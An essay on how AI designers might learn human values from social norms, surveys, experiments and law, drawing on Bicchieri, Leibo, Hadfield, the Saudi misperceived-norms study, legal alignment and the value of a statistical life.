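### Two definitions of a norm

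The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people prefer and expect. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, a review of her book of that name, explains that she treats norms as rules people prefer to follow on certain conditions. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members prefer to follow it when they expect two things:

1. Most other people follow it (an empirical expectation).
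2. Most other people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

People carry umbrellas in the rain whatever anyone else does or thinks, so carrying one is not a social norm. Someone who would keep her promises even if nobody else did is following a moral rule of her own. Marta is following a social norm if she stays late at work because she thinks her colleagues stay and expect her to, and would otherwise go home. This is true whether or not she approves of staying late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes Bicchieri's view that people's beliefs about what is right match their behaviour only when they prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will.

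To find out whether Marta's office has such a norm, a researcher would have to ask people what they think their colleagues do and approve of, and what they would do if they learned otherwise. The researcher could not learn any of this from a record of when each person leaves.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms by how people react to each other. On this definition, a behaviour is normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is any act or remark that conveys social approval or disapproval, so a smile counts as well as a fine. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it mainly because of precedent. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because others do. If all their memories of phone calls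 were edited so that people said "duck duck duck" instead, they would say that too.

Leibo and colleagues also define sensitivity to sanctions by an imaginary change to a person's memory. Marta is sensitive to disapproval of leaving early if:

P(she leaves early | her memories, with disapproval added) < P(she leaves early | her memories as they are)

This definition doesn't require anyone to disapprove of Marta herself. She may only have heard two colleagues complain about a third who had already gone home. An observer using the definition should therefore record gossip as well as reprimands.

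People's reactions to a violation can show what a norm requires. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of the Turkana, herders in Kenya who sometimes raid other groups for cattle. Researchers described a warrior who had failed to contribute to a raid and asked which penalties people would support, such as criticising him or refusing to let a daughter marry him. People supported penalties much more often when the warrior had been cowardly than when he had lacked skill. The norm apparently required courage rather than success, which a record of who had fought well could not have shown.

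The observer must also recognise disapproval, which takes different forms in different places. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada and misunderstood their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to show their disapproval more and more plainly.

Whether an office has a norm can depend on which of the two definitions we use. Suppose everyone in Marta's office thinks the others would resent someone who left early, but in fact nobody would. There is a norm on Bicchieri's definition, because the expectations exist, but probably not on Leibo and colleagues' definition, because nobody expresses disapproval. A system that recorded only sanctions would miss the expectations that keep people from leaving early.

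A survey of beliefs has a different weakness, because people can't state many of the norms they follow. Leibo and colleagues call these implicit norms. Few people could say how far to stand from a friend during a conversation, but most would notice if someone stood too close. Diners recognise a stingy tip without having an exact rule for a proper one. A researcher would learn more about such norms by asking people to judge particular cases than by asking them to state the rule.

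An implicit norm can conflict with a stated one. On a road with a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, drivers may expect each other to drive 75 and honk at anyone who doesn't.

### Fitting into a community

Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues use these definitions in their theory of appropriateness. They suggest that a person decides what to do much as a language model continues a text, by completing a pattern based on the current situation and memories of what people did and how others reacted. The same person follows different patterns with friends, with family and at work. Similarly, a joke that suits an AI comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service one.

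Economists usually start with individuals' preferences and ask how to combine them into a decision for society. Leibo and colleagues reverse this and explain an individual's decision as a compromise between many possibly conflicting patterns of approval and disapproval.

They also reject alignment as the main goal for AI. In their view, talk of alignment suggests that people share some deep objective and would agree if they understood one another. They think societies contain real disagreements that no argument will remove, and hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts. Trying to align everybody could then mean one group imposing its values on the rest. This is a good reason to distrust a single list of human values, but it doesn't show that individuals have no values of their own. People who need help settling a conflict must already care about different things.

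Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, makes a related argument. Developers commonly assume that values are in people's heads, collect them as ratings, and build them into a model. Hadfield, in *Alignment is social*, calls this a poor account of how people come to agree on acceptable behaviour. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People live in cooperative groups, which depend on shared judgements about what is acceptable.
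2. Groups reach these judgements through social processes. Courts are one example, but so is a conversation about whether a co-worker should have left the milk out.
3. The judgements change as people and circumstances change.
4. An AI system should therefore be able to work out what a group currently accepts, instead of storing what people accepted when its developers collected the data.

She calls this ability normative competence. A person who moved to an unfamiliar community could eventually work out its rules by watching, and she wants AI systems to be able to do the same.

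A member of Hadfield's audience asked whether each person carries a model of these norms that developers could extract with ratings. Hadfield agreed that people have such models but said the norms keep changing, as they did with masks during the COVID pandemic. This is a strong objection to collecting data only once, but a strong individualist could accept it and collect new ratings every month. Her argument therefore supports the social view mainly as a claim about evidence. She also makes a bolder claim about what values are, describing them as the outcome of a system of behaviour rather than as objects or data, but the need for fresh data does not establish that claim.

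Her account is also about predicting what a community will condemn, not judging whether it should. When someone asked whether AI systems should be allowed to change norms, she said this was a different kind of question, one for people to decide through their institutions.

### Why arbitrary norms may matter

Some norms, such as rules about sharing food, directly affect people's welfare, while others, such as many dress codes, do not. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls the first kind important rules and the second silly rules, and asks why groups enforce the silly ones.

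Rules about dress or greetings may show whether a group still enforces its rules at all. A hunter who shares his catch needs to know that others will criticise anyone who doesn't, but people may seldom break the rule about sharing. Rules about dress or greetings come up every day, so they give him more chances to see whether violations are punished. Suppose that a healthy group punishes 80 per cent of violations and a failing group punishes 20 per cent. Each punished violation multiplies the odds that the group is healthy by 4. Someone who sees one violation of a food rule and two of a dress code, all punished, can multiply the odds by 64, compared with 4 from the food rule alone.

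In the simulations in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, groups with more silly rules did better if those rules imposed no burden. Groups whose silly rules imposed a small enough burden were also better at keeping members when something shook confidence in enforcement. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a similar benefit for artificial agents that learn by trial and error. The agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect, and could punish each other for eating forbidden kinds. They learned to punish and comply more reliably when the rules also forbade a harmless berry.

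These models show that silly rules could be useful, but they don't show that real dress codes exist for this reason. They still suggest two mistakes for designers of AI systems to avoid. A system that ignored every rule without an obvious purpose might weaken people's confidence in the other rules. A system that took such rules literally might conclude that lawyers value ties, when they may value belonging to a profession that keeps up its standards.

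Silly rules are also a good test of normative competence, because a model can't already know a rule that someone has just invented. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a language model into a group of models that were discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response.", so the newcomer lost the benefit of their reasoning. Across 48 rules, newcomers that had only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. They did much better with an added component that looked for norms and edited their messages, but the results varied greatly with the rule and the model.

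Wynn and colleagues then gave the group some habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule required a particular symbol, but members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component concluded that all four were compulsory. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied fewer of the extra habits but still copied some, even when this carried a penalty. In Marta's office, a system with this fault might advise a new employee to stay late and to buy the same brand of coffee as everyone else.

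### Inferring a norm from behaviour

Suppose Marta's assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that her office has a norm of staying until the manager leaves. If the norm exists, each colleague has a 0.9 chance of staying on a given evening. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.5, because about half of them have work to finish. The assistant sees eight colleagues, and all eight stay. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the norm exists is now:

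(0.2 × 0.9⁸) / (0.2 × 0.9⁸ + 0.8 × 0.5⁸) ≈ 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.003) ≈ 0.96

The calculation assumes that the colleagues decide independently. If a deadline would have kept all eight there anyway, their staying is no evidence of a norm and the probability remains 0.2.

Hadfield advises observers to watch what people punish, because punishment sustains norms. The same arithmetic shows why this can be efficient. Suppose one colleague leaves early and another remarks, "Half day today?" If such a remark has a probability of 0.6 when there is a norm and 0.05 when there isn't, it multiplies the odds of a norm by 12, raising the assistant's probability from 0.2 to 0.75. Seeing one colleague stay would raise it only to 0.31, and the assistant would need to see five stay to get more evidence than the remark provides.

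Neither observation reveals whether anybody thinks the norm is a good one. Suppose the assistant divides its original 0.2 equally between a norm that most colleagues endorse and one that few endorse. People comply equally often in both cases:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance that each colleague stays | Probability after seeing eight stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
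| A norm that most endorse | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| A norm that few endorse | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

The two kinds of norm remain equally probable no matter how many people the assistant watches. The sarcastic remark doesn't favour endorsement, because people also express disapproval for show. Leibo and colleagues point out that condemning a violation can signal group membership, and that on social media a huge number of people can do this with almost no effort, which creates an illusion of unanimity.

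### What Saudi men thought other men thought

A misperceived norm is one that persists because people wrongly believe that most others support it. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found an example in Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15 per cent of women aged 15 and over had jobs in 2017. Under the custom of male guardianship, husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives worked.

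In October 2017 the researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. They answered anonymously on their phones, seated so that neighbours could not see. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men underestimated the share in their own session.

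The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figures. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| Outcome | Men who did not see the figures | Men who saw the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
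| Later said that his wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Said that she had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Said that she had a job outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (not significant) |
| Said he would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The figures raised sign-ups from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent among men who had not overestimated support, but sign-ups changed little, from 30.9 to 28.2 per cent, among those who had. This is what one would expect if men were responding to a corrected belief, though the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant. The effect was about the same when Bursztyn and colleagues looked only at men who had supported women's work from the start, so the figures did not work only by changing opponents' minds.

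To check whether the men had only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country and used a list experiment with half of them. Some men saw three statements about the labour market and said how many they agreed with, but not which. Others saw the same three plus the statement about women. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of men who agreed with the extra statement, without any individual revealing his opinion. That share was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly. In this survey, 92 per cent of men underestimated support.

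In a later experiment, a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of the women who heard only that the company supported women's employment, 18 per cent chose the malls, compared with 33 per cent of those who also learned that 82 per cent of young married men approved of women working outside the home. The share who turned up to work in a mall was 15 per cent in the first group and 27 per cent in the second.

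It is less clear why the mistake persisted. In another survey, men who discussed the subject very often with male friends and relatives estimated support at about 80 per cent on average, while men who discussed it very rarely estimated about 44 per cent. The lack of discussion may have kept the mistake going, but men who expected disapproval may also have avoided the subject.

### How often correcting the mistake helps

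People in many places seem to misjudge each other's opinions. *Are men's preferences for couple equity misperceived?* covers 24,000 people in six countries. Most men in each country preferred to share household tasks equally with their partners, and people in all six underestimated how many did. In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá supported working mothers but substantially underestimated other people's support, especially fathers'. Correcting this mistake led women to search harder for jobs, but the effect was mainly among women who were already working or looking for work.

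Correcting people's beliefs about what others think does not always change their behaviour. Geiger (2025) reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, by 7.5 to 20.8 percentage points. Telling them the true figures did little except make them slightly more willing to express their own views. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026) corrected people's beliefs about support for a carbon tax. Those who had underestimated support donated no more than before, while those who had overestimated it donated less.

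One reason may be that people often misperceive one norm while perceiving others correctly. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh. Like the married men, the students underestimated support for women working outside the home. But only 14 per cent of the men and 23 per cent of the women disagreed that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and students did not underestimate how many disagreed. Learning the true level of support for women's work had no clear effect on students' own expectations of working. It also lowered their estimate of how many male students thought a young child would be fine with a working mother, from about 29 to 21 per cent.

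This result affects how we should interpret the 87 per cent in the first experiment. A man can think that women should be *allowed* to work outside the home and still not want his wife to do so while their children are small. Even among the men who saw the true figures, about two-thirds chose the gift card. The experiment shows that many men had misjudged one norm, but not that this mistake was the only thing keeping women at home.

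### What the experiment costs each view

If an AI system had inferred Saudi men's values from how families lived and from what men feared others would say, it would have wrongly concluded that most of them opposed women working outside the home. This is a problem for the strong social view. A defender might reply that the community valued keeping women at home even though most men privately disagreed, just as a court can be committed to fair hearings after its judges have stopped caring about them. But a court has declared purposes to which people can hold its judges. The Saudi norm seems to have depended partly on a mistake about other people's opinions, and it weakened when men learned the truth, so there seems to be little reason to call it a value of the community.

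The experiment is also a problem for individualists who trust people's private choices as evidence of their values. The men chose between the gift card and the job service in private, yet news about their neighbours' opinions changed their choices. The neighbours could not see the sign-up, but they might eventually see a wife going to work. Choosing in private therefore does not remove social pressure if the consequences will be public. A system that treated the first group's choices as revealed preferences would have inferred that three-quarters of the men cared more about $5 than about their wives' chances of a job.

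The evidence fits other individualist views better. Men's conduct had hidden their disagreement with the norm, and asking them anonymously for their own opinions revealed it. Bicchieri's definition also suits these individualists, because it explains the norm by preferences and expectations that are all in individual minds. They must still accept that a man's opinion of women working did not reliably predict what he would do unless a researcher also asked what he thought other men believed. The same questions could help Marta. If her colleagues say anonymously that they don't mind when people leave, but each thinks the others do, her assistant can tell her so.

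### Norms set by the powerful and norms of different groups

If Marta's manager really does punish people who leave early, correcting a mistaken belief would not help. The norm would be real, but it might serve only the manager. Records of sanctions give most weight to people whose disapproval has consequences, and they may leave out everyone else. Bursztyn and colleagues' main experiment has a similar problem, since husbands made the choice and nobody asked the wives what they wanted. An earlier national survey had found that 92 per cent of Saudi women supported women working outside the home. A system that learned from successful enforcement would have learned more about what the guardians wanted than about what these women wanted.

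Differences between groups also create a statistical problem. Suppose 90 per cent of people in one department stay until the manager leaves, while another department of the same size has the opposite norm and only 10 per cent stay. Across both departments, 50 per cent stay, which is what Marta's assistant would expect if there were no norm. The assistant would tell a newcomer to do as she liked, and she might offend people in either department.

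People's statements about their norms can also leave out a compromise they would accept. Leibo and colleagues note that people usually tell each other what they think is best ("this is how we do it around here") and seldom mention their second choice. If half of a firm favours suits and half favours jeans, everyone might be content with a jacket and no tie. But nobody would recommend it, so a system that relied on their advice would learn only the two extremes.

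### How defenders of the social view can reply

Defenders of the social view can reply that norms are not the same as values. Like Benjamin Lay, a Saudi man who thought the norm unfair to women could appeal to standards he shared with its supporters. This reply protects the moderate social view, but it doesn't justify treating a community's enforced rules as a record of its values.

They can also question whether private opinions are as independent as the Saudi case suggests. When researchers in the six-country study told people how many men preferred to share household tasks equally, people's own stated preferences changed. A designer who removes the influence of people's beliefs about each other may therefore not find a fixed private value. In the Saudi experiment, though, 87 per cent of the men held their opinion while believing that far fewer others did, so people can hold an opinion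 even when they underestimate how many others share it.

Hadfield's argument supports a better reply. She wants AI systems to follow the processes by which people settle what is acceptable, including discussion, as well as the current rules. On this view, the Saudi norm persisted because one of those processes was working badly. Men seldom talked about the subject, and it took a survey to reveal what they thought. But a defender who says the process was working badly needs some idea of what it should have achieved, and the obvious answer is that the norm should have reflected people's opinions. The social process therefore gets part of its authority from individual opinions.

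This reply has more trouble with power, because the people who benefit from a norm may also control the discussion of it. A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions could drift away from what people want, especially once AI agents do much of those institutions' work. Hadfield agreed that institutions can go badly wrong, and gave the influence of corporate money on American politics as an example. She stressed that an AI system can follow human institutions without taking part in them, and proposed using juries of ordinary people to judge which behaviour is acceptable. A jury drawn by lot would at least include some of the people whose disapproval usually has no effect, and Marta's manager would have the same single vote on it as the colleague who left early.

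## Using law and institutions as evidence

Judges usually have to explain their decisions, which juries seldom do. If Marta sued for unpaid overtime, a court would have to decide whether waiting at her desk for the manager to leave counted as work. The judge would start from the statute that defines working time, compare her case with earlier ones, and publish the reasons for the decision. A higher court could overturn the decision, and the legislature could rewrite the statute. An observer could learn more about how employers' demands weigh against employees' free time from that one judgment than from months of watching when employees go home.

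Law can also supply information that a scan of Vera's brain cannot. If a court in her country had ruled on whether a patient who said nothing had consented, the ruling would help a system work out what her wish for hospitals to respect consent involves. The judge's reasons might help with cases the court never heard, such as that of a patient who nodded without understanding the question.

### Training AI systems on law

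Nay (2023) made the early case for using law in this way in *Law Informs Code*, which first circulated in 2022. Nay describes public law as a knowledge base of values that citizens have endorsed through democratic procedures. Legislators can lose their jobs if they misjudge what voters want, so a statute should reflect their best guess about public opinion. Nay considers statutes better evidence than polls, which rarely cover local or obscure issues and give different results when the wording changes. Statutes also show how legislators weigh trade-offs. When they ban phone calls while driving, for example, they judge that the danger outweighs the convenience.

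Nay prefers law to ethical theory as the main guide for AI. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct and have no accepted way to settle the question or update the answer, whereas a court can end a dispute and a legislature can amend a statute. But a court's ruling on what the law requires doesn't settle whether the law is right, which is the question ethical theories try to answer. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who held power in the past, and suggests giving less weight to laws that express citizens' views poorly because of historical injustice. To set those weights, a designer would need a standard of injustice that doesn't come from those laws.

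Researchers now call this field legal alignment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey it and describe several ways to use law. A system could obey the laws that would apply to a person doing the same job. It could interpret its instructions as judges interpret statutes, an approach that Luxi He and colleagues explored in 2025 for the ambiguous rules that developers write for chatbots. Designers could also copy a legal relationship, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. A designer can borrow judges' methods or trustees' duties without believing that statutes record what people value, because the content of laws matters only when a system takes its goals or limits from them.

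Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient for a safe and ethical system. Developers already use some legal texts. Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles for training, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. These texts have very different claims to legitimacy. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration after long debate, while Apple wrote its terms and left customers to accept them.

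Even a very explicit text leaves room for interpretation. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits, using the same driving data. The programs differed significantly in how many tickets they issued and for what. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a driver who crossed the limit twice in a minute committed one offence or two. A designer therefore needs court decisions as well as the statute.

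### How courts and customs complete a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective with a contract. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract does not cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten. Nobody can foresee every event, and writing terms for even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or because a court will know more when the problem arises. AI designers leave gaps in objectives for similar reasons.

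In their main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. The reward does not cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract did not mention vases either would walk around it. Her contract has implied terms, which courts and customs supply, and she knows that if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building robots that can predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss. In simplified form:

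score = reward for the task − (probability of condemnation × weight of condemnation)

Suppose the robot can move ten boxes by the direct route, which breaks the vase, or eight by going around. It earns one point per box and loses 5 points multiplied by the probability of condemnation. If the probability of condemnation for breaking the vase is 0.9, the direct route scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the robot goes around and scores 8. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, hardly anyone will care about the vase. With a probability of 0.1, the direct route scores 9.5 and the robot takes it. But if the injured people believe the vase is sacred, the probability rises again. A fixed rule about vases, or about leaving surroundings undisturbed, would get at least one of these cases wrong.

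Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish this from learning preferences, because the robot predicts how a group will respond rather than how one person ranks the options. They also think a full account of the group's responses would have to start from individuals' perceptions and actions, so a moderate individualist could accept most of their proposal.

The proposal is less convincing when a community condemns the wrong things. If the vase belonged to somebody the neighbours despised, the robot would predict little criticism and break it, whereas a worker who cared about the owner would walk around it. Courts can do better than custom here, because an owner can sue even if her neighbours despise her. But she can sue only if the law recognises her as an owner, and in Benjamin Lay's Pennsylvania the law treated enslaved people as property.

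### The price of a small risk of death

Designers can also try to read values from the sums that institutions pay. Suppose workers accept a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year in return for an extra $1,000. Economists use such figures to calculate the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = extra pay / extra risk = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

If 10,000 people take the job, each year their employers pay an extra $10 million and on average one more worker dies. The $10 million figure describes how these workers trade money against small risks. None of them has agreed to die for that amount, and most would presumably refuse any sum for certain death.

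Governments use the value of a statistical life to judge whether safety rules are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation set its figure at $2.5 million in 1993 (Gribbin, 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). Its *Revised Departmental Guidance* (2011) gives $5.8 million for 2008, and its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives $9.6 million. By 2021 the figure was $11.6 million, according to the Institute for Safer Trucking's *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life*. Inflation explains part of the rise, but the 2008 figure also drew on newer research. The official value of a life can therefore change greatly even if people feel the same about danger.

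Inferring values from wages has the same weakness as inferring them from other choices. A worker may not know the risk or may have no safer job available, and the jobs people do can change their attitudes to danger. Someone deep in debt might accept the extra risk for $300, which implies a value of $3 million, but that doesn't mean he cares less about staying alive. An agency that applies one average figure to everybody is making a decision about equality that it could not have derived from wages.

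In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to a single figure for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A system that used the commission's figure to measure how much people value children would have had to halve its estimate that day, though there is no reason to think parents had come to care less.

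A different set of numbers comes from the cost of saving lives. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates from published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States. They calculated the net cost of each for every year of life it saved. To compare these costs with the value of a statistical life, suppose that preventing a death gives someone 40 more years and that each year counts equally:

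| Figure | Dollars per year of life |
|---|---|
| Median medical measure | 19,000 |
| Median of all measures | 42,000 |
| Median measure to reduce injuries | 48,000 |
| Department of Transportation's 1993 figure, divided by 40 | 62,500 |
| The workers' $10 million, divided by 40 | 250,000 |
| Department of Transportation's 2021 figure, divided by 40 | 290,000 |
| Median measure to control toxins | 2,800,000 |

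The department's 1993 figure is the fairest comparison, because prices have risen since Tengs and colleagues did their survey. Individual measures varied even more widely than the medians, with some saving more money than they cost and others costing over $10 billion per year of life saved.

These costs don't by themselves show how much people value the years of life saved. If a vaccine saves a year of life for $19,000, people may have been willing to pay ten times as much. A cost is evidence of a value only when somebody knowingly accepts or refuses it, and economists can calculate the cost of a measure that nobody ever adopts.

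Even an adopted measure can be hard to interpret. The United States spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions from certain phosphorus plants, according to NCPA, an American think tank. This saved at most one life a decade, at a cost of $5.4 million for each year of life. Perhaps people dread radiation more than other dangers, or think a factory has no right to impose even a tiny risk on its neighbours. The regulators may have made a mistake, or the law may have limited how far they could consider cost. In 2001, for instance, the US Supreme Court held that regulators may not consider cost when they set national air-quality standards. The $5.4 million figure is consistent with all of these explanations, so a designer would have to read the statute and the agency's stated reasons to tell them apart.

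The wage figures come closest to showing what particular people would accept for themselves, though only among the jobs they could get. The official figure reflects a decision about how a government should treat everyone's risks, and the survey mostly shows how expensive it is to save lives by different means. People may not have an exact price of a life in mind for these numbers to measure. A designer who needs a figure for a road-safety system has good reason to use the official one, since the agency has published it and people can challenge it, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding about what the public values.

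### Whose preferences become law

Nay's argument depends on legislators giving voters roughly what they want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this using 1,779 survey questions put to Americans between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income Americans and among the affluent, at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded where major interest groups stood and whether the government made the change within four years. Middle-income support predicted policy when they considered it alone, but it made almost no difference once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups.

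Critics answer that the two income groups mostly want the same things. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, points out that their preferences correlated at 0.78 in Gilens and Page's own data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that the rich and the middle agreed on more than 90 per cent of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle.

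Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, looked at issues on which the middle class and the rich differ in their levels of support. Suppose 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the middle class favour three policies, and 70, 50 and 20 per cent of the rich do. The groups differ by ten points on every policy but rank the policies in the same order, so a government that enacted the most popular one would make the same choice whichever group it followed. Enns found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the rich.

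This is fairly good news for a designer who wants to learn from statutes, because a law that both groups wanted is evidence of their preferences even if politicians listened only to the rich. But it weakens Nay's explanation of why statutes should be trustworthy. If the middle class gets its way because the rich happen to agree, its influence could disappear on issues where the two groups disagree.

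The agreement also leaves out the poor. *Who Gets Represented?* reports that the average preferences on welfare of high- and low-income Americans differ by more than thirty points, and that middle-income Americans are much closer to the rich. A welfare law could therefore suit most voters without accurately reflecting what its recipients value.

The absence of a law is weaker evidence than its presence. Gilens and Page estimated that the government adopted about 45 per cent of proposals when four-fifths of the affluent were in favour, and about 18 per cent when only one-fifth were. If these were the only two levels of support, a proposal's adoption would raise the odds that most of the affluent favoured it by a factor of 2.5 (45/18). Its failure would reduce those odds by only about a third (55/82 ≈ 0.67), because most proposals fail even when the affluent like them. A system that treated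 every missing law as a sign of public opposition would often be wrong.

### Unjust laws and missing laws

Kolt and colleagues hold that a properly aligned AI system would not obey laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with too few votes to change it. If AI systems could choose which laws to follow, they might weaken the principle that the law applies equally to everyone.

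One possible answer is to align systems with international human rights law where national law violates it. This would work for slavery, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits, but it would settle few arguments about tax. The designer would also have to decide that human rights should override a national statute, even though the country's courts may disagree.

Powerful interests can produce bad laws more quietly. A regulated industry may gain so much influence over its regulator that the rules come to reflect what the industry wants. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI could create a similar problem. If AI systems help draft statutes and other AI systems then learn from them, the statutes will gradually become worse evidence of what people value, even if nobody intends this.

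Most of what people care about never becomes law. Parents have a legal duty to feed and house their children, but usually none to listen to them. Nay acknowledges that public law consists more of prohibitions than of goals to pursue, so it may be of little help to a system meant to improve people's lives. The absence of a law also does not show that a matter is unimportant. A legislature may choose not to ban lies between friends because enforcing honesty would require intolerable surveillance.

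Lawmakers also write many rules expecting the police to enforce them only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. The car would obey the statute more strictly than the public, and perhaps the legislators, wanted.

Laws also differ from place to place. Suppose a hospital in Vera's country buys an AI system from a company in Thea's country, and the system runs on servers in a third country. The designer could follow the law where the hospital, the company, the servers or the patient is. Lawyers have established rules for such conflicts, and those rules might well favour the patient's location. But they determine which law governs an examination, not what anyone values. If Vera fell ill on holiday in Thea's country, a different rule about silent patients would apply to her even though her wishes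 were the same.

### How far law can correct itself

Defenders of law can reply that it has ways to correct its own mistakes. People can appeal against a judgment, challenge a statute under the constitution or vote out the legislators who passed it. Kolt and colleagues add that a system that followed current law would receive these corrections without its developers having to decide what to change, as long as they kept its legal sources up to date. This gives law an advantage over a set of ratings that a developer collected once, and over the norm in Marta's office, which nobody wrote down and nobody has the authority to repeal.

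These corrections can take a long time, especially when the people who most need them have no vote. Pennsylvania passed an act for the gradual abolition of slavery in 1780, 42 years after the Quakers disowned Lay. The act freed children born after it passed, but only after 28 years of service, and it left most people who were already enslaved as slaves for life. Ending slavery throughout the United States took a civil war and a constitutional amendment. For most of that time, a system that followed the statutes would have been further from the truth about slavery than one that followed Lay's book.

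A designer can reduce this delay by including the arguments that lost. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. One judge, John Marshall Harlan, dissented and wrote that the constitution was colour-blind. The court did not reject segregation in public schools until 1954, 58 years after Harlan's reasons entered the law reports. A system that weighted legal texts by their authority would have given his dissent almost no weight. Giving all dissents more weight would not have solved the problem, since most dissents never become law and many should not. The system could have sided with Harlan in 1896 only if it had a reason to conclude that he was right and the court was wrong.

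## Deciding when the sources disagree

Designers need a way to choose between sources whenever a survey conflicts with a statute, or people's ratings conflict with their norms. A designer in 1896 would have had the same problem with Harlan's dissent and the court's ruling. The procedure below combines arguments that Sen, Armstrong and Mindermann, Bicchieri, Hadfield and others made for narrower purposes. None of them proposed the whole procedure, and nobody has tested it.

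1. Classify the decision. It may be private (it mostly affects the person making it), shared (people have to live with a common answer) or part of a role (someone acts on another's behalf, as a doctor does).
2. List what each source of data could reveal about the decision.
3. Discount each source for its known distortions, such as a leading question, fear of disapproval, or a law made without the people it governs.
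4. State the value that best explains the remaining evidence, and test it. Would people endorse it on reflection? Would it survive everyone knowing what the others think? Who bears its costs? Does it predict new cases?
5. Where disagreement remains, record who disagrees and why. Do not average it away.

Which evidence counts most depends on the kind of matter. In a private matter, it is the person's own considered choices and words. In a shared matter, evidence is needed from everyone affected, including people whose disapproval normally has no effect. When someone acts in a role, the standards of that role limit what they may do, even if the client would prefer otherwise.

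The first step, classifying the decision, is the easiest to get wrong. Saudi custom treated a wife's job as her husband's decision, and a designer who accepted that classification would have asked only husbands. It therefore makes sense to ask early who will bear the burdens of the decision, and to reclassify it if any of those people haven't been consulted.

### Two decisions about organ donation

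Suppose Ruth dies in an English intensive care unit. Her organs could save several people, but she never recorded whether she wanted to donate them. The hospital's AI system has to brief the nurse who will speak to her husband. Meanwhile, a health ministry abroad uses a similar system to decide between an opt-in law, under which people are donors only if they register, and an opt-out law, under which they are donors unless they object.

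The question about Ruth is private because it concerns her body, though her husband and the nurse also have a role in answering it. The ministry's question is shared because everyone in the country will live under the same default.

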